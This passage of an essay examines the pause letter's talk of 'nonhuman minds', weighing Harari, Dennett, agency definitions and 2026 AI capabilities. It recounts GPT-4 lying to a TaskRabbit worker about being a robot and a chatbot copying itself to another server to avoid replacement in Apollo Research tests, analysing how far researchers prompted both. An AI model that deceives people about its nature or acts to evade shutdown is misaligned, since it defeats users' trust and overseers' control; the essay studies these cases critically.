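The Institute replied "That's OK" to readers who still thought AGI was hype, and gave them three cases of harm. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. And a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. These are mostly cases of misuse and unsafe products, and they would fit better in the critics' list of real harms than in the letter's question about minds. The Institute also listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic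 power as deeply concerning, and denied that anyone had to choose between the two sets of problems. Tegmark made the same reply in TIME, comparing the complaint about distraction to refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because of climate change.

The Institute does not explain or defend the word "minds" anywhere in the FAQs, although Bender had attacked the phrase "digital mind" that week. The closest it comes is "Regardless how we name it", but "it" there refers to AGI.

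The Institute did not make its strongest argument, which is that the disputed question is about nonhuman minds that "might eventually" outsmart us. Bender's objection that nobody has built a digital mind therefore does not contradict the question. Because the question is about the future, it also does not overstate what GPT-4 could do in March 2023. The same defence does not work for the sentence about "ever more powerful digital minds", which has no such hedge and describes AI labs as already developing and deploying them.

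### Harari's case for the word "agent"

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, signed the pause letter and has since defended agent-centred language more openly than the Institute has. The Institute tends to treat such language as shorthand for competence, whereas Harari thinks it describes AI correctly and that the alternative is dangerous.

His clearest recent statement is a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). "It is an agent", he said of AI, because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself. A knife is a tool, he argued, because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, whereas AI is like a knife that can decide for itself. He had used stronger images before. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, he compared the situation to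 the arrival of an alien species that would take away our power to control the world, except that this one was coming from California. Gardels's interview for Noema, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, describes AI as an "alien agent".

Harari explained at Davos that he had begun with agents because people make "the big mistake" of thinking that they can simply use these systems. He told the half-legendary story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. Harari said that everybody understands a hired soldier might rebel, but leaders who plan to have AI fight their wars do not consider that it could take power from them.

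Lanier expects carelessness from people who see AI as a creature, whereas Harari expects people who see it as a tool to give it powers they would never give a stranger. Both men are predicting human behaviour, and they support their predictions only with stories, Lanier's about two air crashes and Harari's about a fifth-century king.

Harari's discussion of legal persons is more useful than the mercenary example because it gives a practical test for what counts as an agent. The law already treats companies as persons, and in some countries rivers and gods too, but human executives or trustees make their decisions. Harari argues that AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a corporation without a human making the decisions. Something is an agent in this sense if it can fill the role without a person deciding on its behalf. The test doesn't require consciousness,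 and Harari says that there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything.

In the same passage he says that AIs are obviously not persons and that they "don't have a body or a mind". This is surprising, because he signed a letter about nonhuman minds. He may have changed his view, or he may use "mind" to mean the capacity to feel, which the letter's drafters presumably did not. Either way, he still describes AI as an agent that does things, but he does not credit it with a "mind", the noun that drew the most criticism. He also mentioned the companies, warning his audience that AI "immigrants" would probably be loyal to some corporation or government across the ocean.

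He also goes well beyond the claim about competence. At Davos he said the last four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and that they had already learned how to lie. The Institute says its argument does not need inner motives such as a will to survive.

### The TaskRabbit test

Harari's favourite illustration of AI deception is the TaskRabbit case that the Institute mentioned in its FAQs. He told it on the American television programme *Morning Joe* in 2024. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, so it went to TaskRabbit and asked a human to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker believed it. Quanta Magazine calls this account "wildly misleading".

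The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release, published a log of the run after the story drew more attention than the testers expected. Readers can check the story against this log. The table follows the center's *The TaskRabbit example*.

| Part of the test | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a puzzle-solving service | Researchers |
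| A TaskRabbit account, the false name "Mary Brown" and a debit card with $250 | Researchers |
| The job description, the offer of $20 and the choice of worker | GPT-4 |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| The idea of asking the same worker to solve a further CAPTCHA | A researcher |
| The excuse about poor eyesight | GPT-4 |

The worker opened the account within minutes and didn't ask who "Mary" was. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA. It proposed delegating the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. A researcher replaced that line with one saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle and afterwards asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. By then GPT-4 had met yet another CAPTCHA, which it sent him along with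 its excuse. That puzzle had expired by the time he answered, and the researcher ended the run without GPT-4 having got into the account.

Melanie Mitchell examined the test in 2023 and found that GPT-4 had received massive human support, according to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a newsletter post by thinkingaides that traces how the tale spread. The Center's log supports her finding. GPT-4 did not come up with the plan to hire somebody, and it would have got stuck without the hint.

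Before GPT-4 lied to the worker, it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and then that it should make up an excuse. Quanta leaves out both lines and explains the excuse as a statistically likely continuation, since the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor eyesight. That may explain why GPT-4 chose this excuse, but it had already written down its decision to hide what it was. The researchers had pushed it towards concealment by providing a false name, but in the parts of the exchange that the Center published, nobody tells GPT-4 to deny being a machine.

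The Institute's phrase, "could be prompted into tricking", therefore holds up rather well. Readers can tell from "prompted" that people set the deception going, though not which people. Harari's version removes the researchers and presents an assisted test as a scheme. As Quanta points out, his account closely follows the one in OpenAI's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's training and failures, and OpenAI left out the prompts and the interventions there. In a clear example of what Vinsel calls criti-hype, a prominent critic of the technology repeated a company's startling account of its own product to millions of people as a warning.

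In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton told a similar story about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that it really did not want anyone to shut it down. Quanta compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The transcripts showed that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to pursue a goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a system card from Anthropic.

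The claim about competence is consistent with both cases, since it requires only that a system can deceive people in pursuit of a goal, wherever the goal came from. But the cases do weaken the support that these two tests give to the claim about a will to survive. AI systems have changed a lot since 2023, and later incidents may support Harari better than the one he chose.

### What the signers agreed to

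Harari and Tegmark defend the wording with conviction, but they are not typical of the people who signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers why they had signed the letter. They wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations in person or by call and the rest through a form.

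Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not, in the words of one anonymous signer, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Another signer had not read all of it. The usual attitude seems to have been that of Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and machine learning in Johannesburg. He said that you weigh up a document like this, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

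Their reasons for signing had little to do with AI minds. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected to companies selling products they did not understand, which he called "just bad engineering". Camilo Rojas of the MIT Media Lab even shared Bender's worry about chatbots. He considered their human-like quality unnecessary and thought developers were paying too little attention to what happens when a machine gives people information as if it were human. A minority of respondents, including the software researcher James Koppel, did fear for humanity's survival.

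The sample is self-selected and, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, "exceptionally small". About three quarters of those emailed contributed nothing, and signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The MIT connection skews the group further. In their shorter article for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec write only that "many" of the signers were not mainly concerned about existential risk, where the longer paper has "a large majority". The answers can't be used to estimate a percentage of all 31,810 signers. But they come from the experts whom the Institute approached before publication, whose names gave the letter much of its authority, and a few cases like Vardi's are enough to show that a person could sign while rejecting most of the text.

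This weakens one defence that the Institute might have used, that thousands of informed people had looked at "nonhuman minds" and found it accurate. Apart from the few who advised on the text, signers could only accept it as written or decline to sign. The Institute conceded in its FAQs that not all signers agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", which understates Vardi's disagreement. A critic who finds the phrase anthropomorphic can therefore fault the people who drafted it, but cannot assume that Vardi or Winfield believes in digital minds.

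The extinction statement, by contrast, has only one sentence, so nobody could have signed it for the sake of other paragraphs.

### The wording after the pause letter

Stuart Russell, an adviser on the letter, defended its wording in 2023 by pointing to experts' ignorance about these systems. Struckman and Kupiec recount that he asked Sébastien Bubeck, who led Microsoft's "sparks" paper on GPT-4, whether the model had developed internal goals and was acting on them. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." If the people who know a system best cannot rule out that it has goals, Russell can fairly support the letter's claim that no one understands these systems, but Bubeck's reply is not evidence that GPT-4 has goals.

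Both men signed the Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people had signed when the Institute released it in October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Institute now counts 134,015. The call does not mention minds, and AI is not the subject of any verb in it, though AFP's reporter explained superintelligence as AI "capable of outsmarting humans". A prohibition is more drastic than a six-month pause, so the Institute evidently did not need the disputed phrase to make a strong demand.

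The Future of Life Institute still uses some agent-centred language. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) warns of a "second species" of intelligence that could deceive people, pursue its own objectives and displace humanity. But it also attacks "giant AI corporations" and says that a handful of technology billionaires should not decide our shared future. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), also from the Institute, opens with companies racing to develop and deploy AI systems, and says they are running a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships.

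In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute called the idea of granting AI legal personhood "profoundly bad". A month later Tsalidis (2026), in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, argued on the Institute's behalf that the liability rules for cars, medicines and power tools should also apply to the most powerful AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended much the same thing in their post attacking the pause letter.

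## Whether a machine can be called a mind or an agent

A person who calls an AI system an agent may mean that it has conscious experiences, that it has goals in the same sense that people do, or only that we predict its behaviour best by assuming it has goals. Tegmark's heat-seeking missile is an agent in the last sense, but few people would call it one in either of the others. In much of the argument over "nonhuman minds", critics attack one of these claims while defenders support another.

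### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used the example of a person playing chess against a computer to illustrate three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. Someone who knows the program can work out the computer's next move by following the instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance. A physicist could in principle trace the energy through the circuits (the physical stance), though people mostly predict this way when something isn't working, as in "Nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in". The player's best hope of predicting the move is to ask which one would be most rational for an opponent who knew the position and wanted to win. This is the intentional stance, which involves treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals.

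Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design. In his view, a player could instead predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs to it, whether or not it was conscious. Calling these "Intentional whatnots" rather than "beliefs" would not change any prediction. Dennett also imagined predicting the inhabitants of a distant planet this way, without supposing that they shared any human feelings. He admitted that this was a sort of anthropomorphizing, but called it "conceptually innocent".

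Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), Dennett went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This leaves almost no difference between having goals and being predictable by somebody who assumes them. His examples include a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, some apple trees that are cautious about concluding that it is spring, and lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". If lightning wants things, saying that an AI system does is not very informative. Dennett guards against this by requiring that the strategy predict a true believer's behaviour reliably and "voluminously". The strategy yields very few predictions about a thermostat, and anyone who knows what a thermostat is for could make them without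 it.

A sceptic may object that goals of this kind exist only in an observer's interpretation. Dennett considers this objection in *The intentional stance* by imagining Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. They would not need to treat us as believers, so perhaps we are not believers from their point of view. He replies that the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective", namely the patterns in human behaviour that an observer can see only by thinking in terms of beliefs and desires.

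Whether AI systems have goals in the sense that people do is still disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a state of affairs to be achieved, and finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have such desires. It treats the usefulness of the intentional stance as evidence of real agency, a weaker claim than Dennett's later view that predictive success is enough to establish it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that "language agents" (programs built around a language model that keep their plans and aims in written English) can have both. The paper allows that a theory tied closely to the workings of the human mind might exclude them.

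Freire and colleagues disagree and find no strong evidence of genuine agency in such systems. They discuss a theory that a model's words have meaning because they correspond to things in the world, and point out that the words could have meaning without the model meaning anything by them. One can use the intentional stance, as Dennett described it in 1971, without settling this question.

But *AI and World Models* (2026) raises a practical objection to the intentional stance. It blames the stance for much of the public's confusion about language models, because people instinctively infer mental states in anything that can converse with them. This reflex is much harder to drop than the method Dennett described, which a person can adopt when playing the computer and drop when repairing it. Researchers can keep the method separate from the reflex by saying that they are using it. *The Rise of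 AI Agent Communities* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, explicitly adopts the stance and sets aside the question of sentience, whereas the pause letter gave its readers no such notice.

### A stricter test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who considered only what the rock does could mistake it for an agent, since it blocks the pipe perfectly.

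Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of reaching the cheese are:

- heading right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70
- heading left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

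If an experimenter now raises the left-hand square's probability to 0.9, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will head left. A clockwork mouse that always ran right would have done equally well before the change, but it would keep running right. A subtler test is to make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips more often than not, in which case it should aim away from the cheese.

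Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The researcher changes one feature of the world at a time, records which rules of behaviour change in response, and draws an arrow for each dependence. An algorithm then identifies the decisions and objectives from the arrows. Under suitable assumptions, a researcher can discover by experiment where the agents are instead of assuming it. The definition does not mention consciousness. It requires the mouse to be "aware" of the change, but the mouse can become aware by learning from repeated trials.

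The test excludes some things that Dennett's later view lets in. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater will still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that, for most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, the training process is an agent but the finished system generally is not. This ought to interest the critics, because most of these researchers worked at DeepMind, and their definition often places the agency partly in whoever built the machine.

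### Mechanomorphism and Deep Blue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn about superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree with the critics that anthropomorphism is a mistake. In the book's online supplement *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject the idea that AI systems will turn on humanity because they resent working without pay, since a machine can be highly intelligent without anything like human resentment. They add that people also make the opposite mistake, which they call mechanomorphism, of assuming that AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. One example is expecting an AI system to keep going like a runaway lawnmower, with no grasp of what its operators meant.

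Their main example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In 1989 he told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He explained that a machine would always remain a tool and that intelligence required intuition and imagination. In February 1996 he played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue. In the first game, the computer offered a pawn, which weakened Kasparov's position in a way that mattered only much later. He lost the game, and called the pawn offer "a wonderful and extremely human move". He then won the match and concluded that the machine had a weird, inflexible intelligence that left him a few more years, but Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

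Deep Blue looked far ahead through an enormous number of positions and judged each one by a fairly crude rule, and the long-term value of a pawn sacrifice showed up in the results. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Kasparov expected it to play like a person with something missing, finding the logical moves and overlooking the inspired ones, a distinction Deep Blue did not make. It lacked the intuition he thought essential, as well as any enjoyment of chess or wish to be the best. A human player who lost those would probably play much worse, but Deep Blue did not need them and behaved as though it "wants to win" without any emotion.

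Kasparov's account of how he won in 1996 also supports Dennett, because he was using the intentional stance on a machine and it worked for a year. He wrote that he had avoided giving the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, since it drifted without one, and that he could "figure out its priorities" and adjust his play.

The example of Deep Blue is a good answer to anyone who argues that a machine can't outsmart people because it has no inner life. It is a weaker reply to critics who never doubted what machines could do. It is also not evidence of whether a system will come to have goals outside the task its makers set, since Deep Blue never had any goal except winning at chess.

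### Persons, brains and machines

Some critics argue that the idea of a machine more intelligent than people is confused, not just unlikely. They draw on what the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what belongs only to the whole. On this view, a person needs a brain to see, think and decide, just as a person needs legs to walk, but it is the person who does these things, not the brain or the legs.

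The critics' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who expect intelligent machines assume that intelligence arises from the physical workings of the brain, so that engineers who copied those workings in another material would have built an intelligent thing.
2. But intelligence belongs to a whole living person who shares a language and a way of life with others. To say that the brain "reads" signals from the eyes and assembles them into a picture only puts a second viewer inside the head, whose vision then needs explaining too.
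3. Many real things resist explanation in terms of their material. Nobody can explain the financial crisis of 2008 by describing what the atoms did.
4. The expectation of superintelligence therefore rests on a confusion, and so do warnings about it.

The second step is a fair warning about how to describe brains, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The fallacy is to ascribe to a part what belongs to the whole, and the pause letter ascribes outsmarting to a whole system. A critic can reply that an AI system isn't a living being among other living beings. This may be true, and it may be a good reason to withhold the word "mind", but it is a claim about what sort of whole can think, not about parts. The financial crisis is also an awkward example for the critics, because it shows that people can build things that need a higher level of description. People built the financial system out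 of contracts, offices and computers, and it ruined many of them, even though no physicist could have described the crisis in terms of particles.

The argument is also about what we can properly call intelligent, but Deep Blue would have beaten Kasparov however that question was answered.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor reports an exchange at a conference in September 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. Before she had finished, Bengio answered, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Bennett and Hacker's criticism of ascribing to the brain what belongs to the whole person applies here, because Vallor had asked about human beings and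 Bengio replied about brains.

Vallor disagrees with Bengio's view of the brain but does not call it absurd. She objects to his definition of superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people "on a vast array of tasks", because it reduces a human being to a bundle of tasks. She points out that we don't call cheetahs superhuman, although they run faster than we do. She takes "superhuman" to mean human but more so, like Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flies, so the word doesn't fit a system that is "dark inside" and has no such qualities to magnify.

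This objection does not apply to the pause letter's word "nonhuman", which does not imply that machines surpass humanity at being human. The word "minds" is harder to defend against it if, as Vallor thinks, AI systems lack even the most basic features of human minds. She still agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and weapons is risky, and that governing it is urgent. She thinks he could have made that case without the word "superhuman".

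### McDermott's warning and strategic polysemy

AI researchers were arguing about such words long before language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticised his colleagues for naming parts of their programs after mental faculties. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate. Such a programmer, McDermott wrote, may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

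Yudkowsky, who defends talk of nonhuman minds, recommends the same test. His essay *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's example of a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. Neither label had any content beyond its name, so if the second is changed to G1073, the program no longer seems to contain any knowledge about happiness.

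McDermott put the burden of proof on people who describe programs in mental terms, but a program's behaviour can meet that burden. Deep Blue would have played the same chess whatever its engineers had named its parts. The language agents in *AI Wellbeing* are a harder case because they have a file called "goals", the sort of label McDermott distrusted. If the program reads the file at every step and acts on its contents, renaming the file G0034 makes no difference to the program's behaviour. The word "goals" is then justified, at least for predicting what the program will do next, but this does not settle whether the program wants anything.

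LaCroix and colleagues update McDermott's complaint. "Agent" is one of their best examples of strategic polysemy, their term for benefiting from a word's richer sense while keeping the narrow one to fall back on. In everyday and philosophical use, an agent acts on its own, deliberates, forms intentions and may be morally responsible. In computing, the word often means no more than a program that turns inputs into outputs, perhaps repeatedly or with a score to maximise. LaCroix and colleagues note that Google describes its AI agents as systems that "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" with some autonomy to make decisions, which sounds much more like the everyday meaning.

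Critics accept that the technical use of "agent" is old and respectable, but they worry that switching between the technical and everyday senses can produce a bad argument from true premises. A speaker shows that an AI system is an agent in the technical sense because it selects actions in pursuit of a goal. The audience knows that agents in the everyday sense have wills of their own and look after their own interests, so everyone concludes that the system has a will of its own, although nobody has argued for it. Harari's Davos speech moved from describing AI as an agent that can decide things to saying that it has acquired a will to survive. He offered the behaviour of recent systems as evidence for the second claim, but a listener could easily have accepted it because of the word "agent" alone.

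LaCroix and colleagues do not always separate the two senses of "agent" from the question of which sense applies to machines. The word has a modest sense, but that does not show that only the modest sense fits machines.

### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) offers an alternative description. It compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing into something that a person can query and rearrange. Somebody who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants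 wrote.

They attribute the temptation to see chatbots as agents to our fondness for stories. People have always passed on knowledge through invented characters, and chatbots are "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". In *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi add that people have long treated bureaucracies, nations and markets as if they were creatures with intentions. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Shalizi (2025) had already described language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

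This resembles Lanier's view of a model as a collaboration between the people whose work went into it, but Farrell and colleagues also say that a real agent would have to perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence came in, and design new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do all this one day, since human brains do. The pause letter's question was about what nonhuman minds "might eventually" do, so the two sides disagree less about the principle than the article's tone suggests. They disagree much more about whether large models are a step towards such a system, and Farrell and colleagues are sure that making the models bigger will not turn them into agents.

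Something may also be both a social technology and an agent. A firm organises what many people know, and Farrell and colleagues mention that companies can have a kind of legal personhood. Kenton and colleagues give a firm as their first example of an agent. A cultural technology can supply the knowledge for a system that adapts its actions to their results, much as a library can supply a general with books on strategy. Farrell and colleagues' argument about where a model's abilities come from is strong, but it bears less directly on how a larger system built around the model will behave.

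### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

The definitions come apart when applied to particular machines.

| | Thermostat | Deep Blue | Language model on a long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it conscious? | No | No | Vallor says no; others leave it open |
| Does it have goals as people do? | Only on Dennett's later view | Only on Dennett's later view | Disputed |
| Does assuming a goal predict it best? | No, its purpose is enough | Yes, for an opponent | Often |
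| Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | No, unless we include its designers | Only if someone changes the rules in its program | Often, if it can find out |

The last question is hard to answer for Deep Blue. If the organisers had declared before a game that the checkmated player would win, the computer would have kept trying to checkmate Kasparov. If an engineer had entered the new rule into the program, the same search would have started looking for ways to get checkmated. One could describe that change as either informing the program or redesigning it.

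Suppose a shopkeeper asks a language model to find out why a website rejects card payments and to fix the fault. The model writes a command, another program runs it and adds the result to the text the model is reading, and the model writes the next command. LaCroix and colleagues describe this kind of loop to show how little is new in "agentic" AI. They are right that the loop is simple, but it lets the result of one action change the next. If the command that normally restarts the payment service has begun to shut it down, the model can read the error message and try something else, whereas the thermostat will go on chilling the room.

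A language model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so it looks like the finished products that Kenton and colleagues mostly do not count as agents. But they also remark that it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that an action now has a different effect. A language model can be told this just as easily, and if it adapts to what it reads, it arguably passes their test for agency without further training.

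The shopkeeper would also predict the next command better by asking what somebody trying to fix the payments would do than by thinking about the statistics of text. Dennett called such predictions precarious even for chess computers, because they assume that the system is well designed for the goal in question. The model might be easier to predict as something trying to make the error message disappear, which is a worse goal for the shopkeeper. So we need to know which goal makes the intentional stance work on a system, as well as whether it works. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written for AI safety researchers, suggests that they stop debating whether a system "is" an agent and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given what they know.

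### What the pause letter needs

Of the letter's four verbs, only "outsmart" requires an agent. Outsmarting people means getting a result despite their efforts to prevent it, so a system that does this has to respond to their moves. "Loss of control" requires something similar if it means that machines take control rather than break down. Both phrases depend either on the claim that we would best predict the system by assuming it has goals, or on the ability to adapt that Kenton and colleagues describe. The system does not have to be conscious or want things as people do.

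The technology writer Venkatesh Rao argues in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* that a special fear of AI makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI. He accepts that AI poses ordinary engineering risks, including drones that kill efficiently. He is unimpressed by talk of systems that think further ahead than humans do, remarking that a printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

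A chess program differs from a bus schedule because it responds to what its opponent does. If the council closes a road, the schedule still lists buses that will not come. A bridge also does not develop a new way to collapse in response to repairs. A system that adapted to attempts to stop it would therefore be a different engineering problem from a bridge, whether or not it felt anything.

Rao's argument does expose a gap in the defenders' case. A mouse is an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*, so meeting that definition isn't enough to justify the letter's alarm. A system would also need broad abilities and goals that lasted beyond a single task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers reserve "goal-directed" for systems with much more, such as planning, coherence and self-awareness. An AI system that met this stronger definition would be frightening, but defenders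 have to show that one does by looking at what AI systems do. A defender who shows only that a system meets the weaker definition, then writes as if it met the stronger one, is making the slide that LaCroix and colleagues describe.

The noun "minds" implies more than any of this requires. A firm can be an agent, and the law can treat it as a person, but hardly anyone would call it a mind, because the word suggests a subjective point of view. Some people who warn about AI use the word in a very weak sense, as when Yudkowsky and Soares write of "a mind like Deep Blue's", but most readers of a public letter would not know that. McDermott's test is to replace a suggestive term with a meaningless label. If the letter had asked about nonhuman G0034s that might eventually outsmart and replace us, it would have made the same claims about what the systems could do without suggesting that they had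 a point of view.

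## Whether AI systems have come to fit the description since 2023

The pause letter's question about what nonhuman minds "might eventually" do sets no date, so evidence from 2026 can't refute it. That evidence can still show whether critics in 2023 were right to call the letter overstated. They may have been right about one of its verbs and wrong about another, since AI systems could come to "outnumber" people without being able to "outsmart" them.

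### "Outnumber"

Companies already run AI systems in large numbers. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working as agents, searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system. The system occurs alongside DNA repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. In early October 2026, nobody yet knew what the new system did.

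People disagree about how much of the search was Claude's own work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported the doubts of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen expert whose team had been sharing unpublished research with Claude. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists could not read them.

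Anthropic's post gives Mestre's guess some support. The company formed the research group in the spring, built a laboratory for it, and put one team in charge of everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. It also wrote that in this new way of working, agents collaborate with humans "in every step of the process", which is hard to reconcile with the word "autonomously" in the post's next paragraph.

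The dispute matters here because it affects what people infer from the number of agents, which is alarming if they act on their own. But 950 copies of one model have the same parameters and differ only in the text each has processed, so one could equally count them as one system running 950 searches. That would be the better description if people directed the searches closely. The number also doesn't grow like a population, because a company adds copies by renting more chips, and the copies stop running when it stops paying.

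Whether AI systems will "outnumber" people is now mostly a question of cost, and few critics disputed the numerical claim in 2023. The word is still misleading because it suggests that a rival population is growing up beside ours.

### "Outsmart"

In 2023 critics objected that exams designed for humans are poor measures of a program and that outsiders could not check the companies' claims. Neither objection applies well to the mathematical results AI systems produced in 2026.

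FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, where the best score had been about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

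Unlike the problems in FrontierMath, which a determined critic could still call an exam, open problems have no known answers. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximately good solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof contained a completely new construction. Later that month, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's AI refuted a hypothesis about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. Many other results had depended on that hypothesis.

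Both results came with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they are correct. Bender and Hanna's statement that language models have no ability to reason is now untenable, at least in any sense that would reassure someone worried about what the models can do.

Lanier's point about the people behind the model still holds, however. Five outside experts accepted another of OpenAI's October proofs, on the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that the company had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

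#### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on much easier questions. Its introduction mentions a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, while one of its test questions is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The 544 questions from Kelly and colleagues at Google come in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but need the same skill. The researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people got it right and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.

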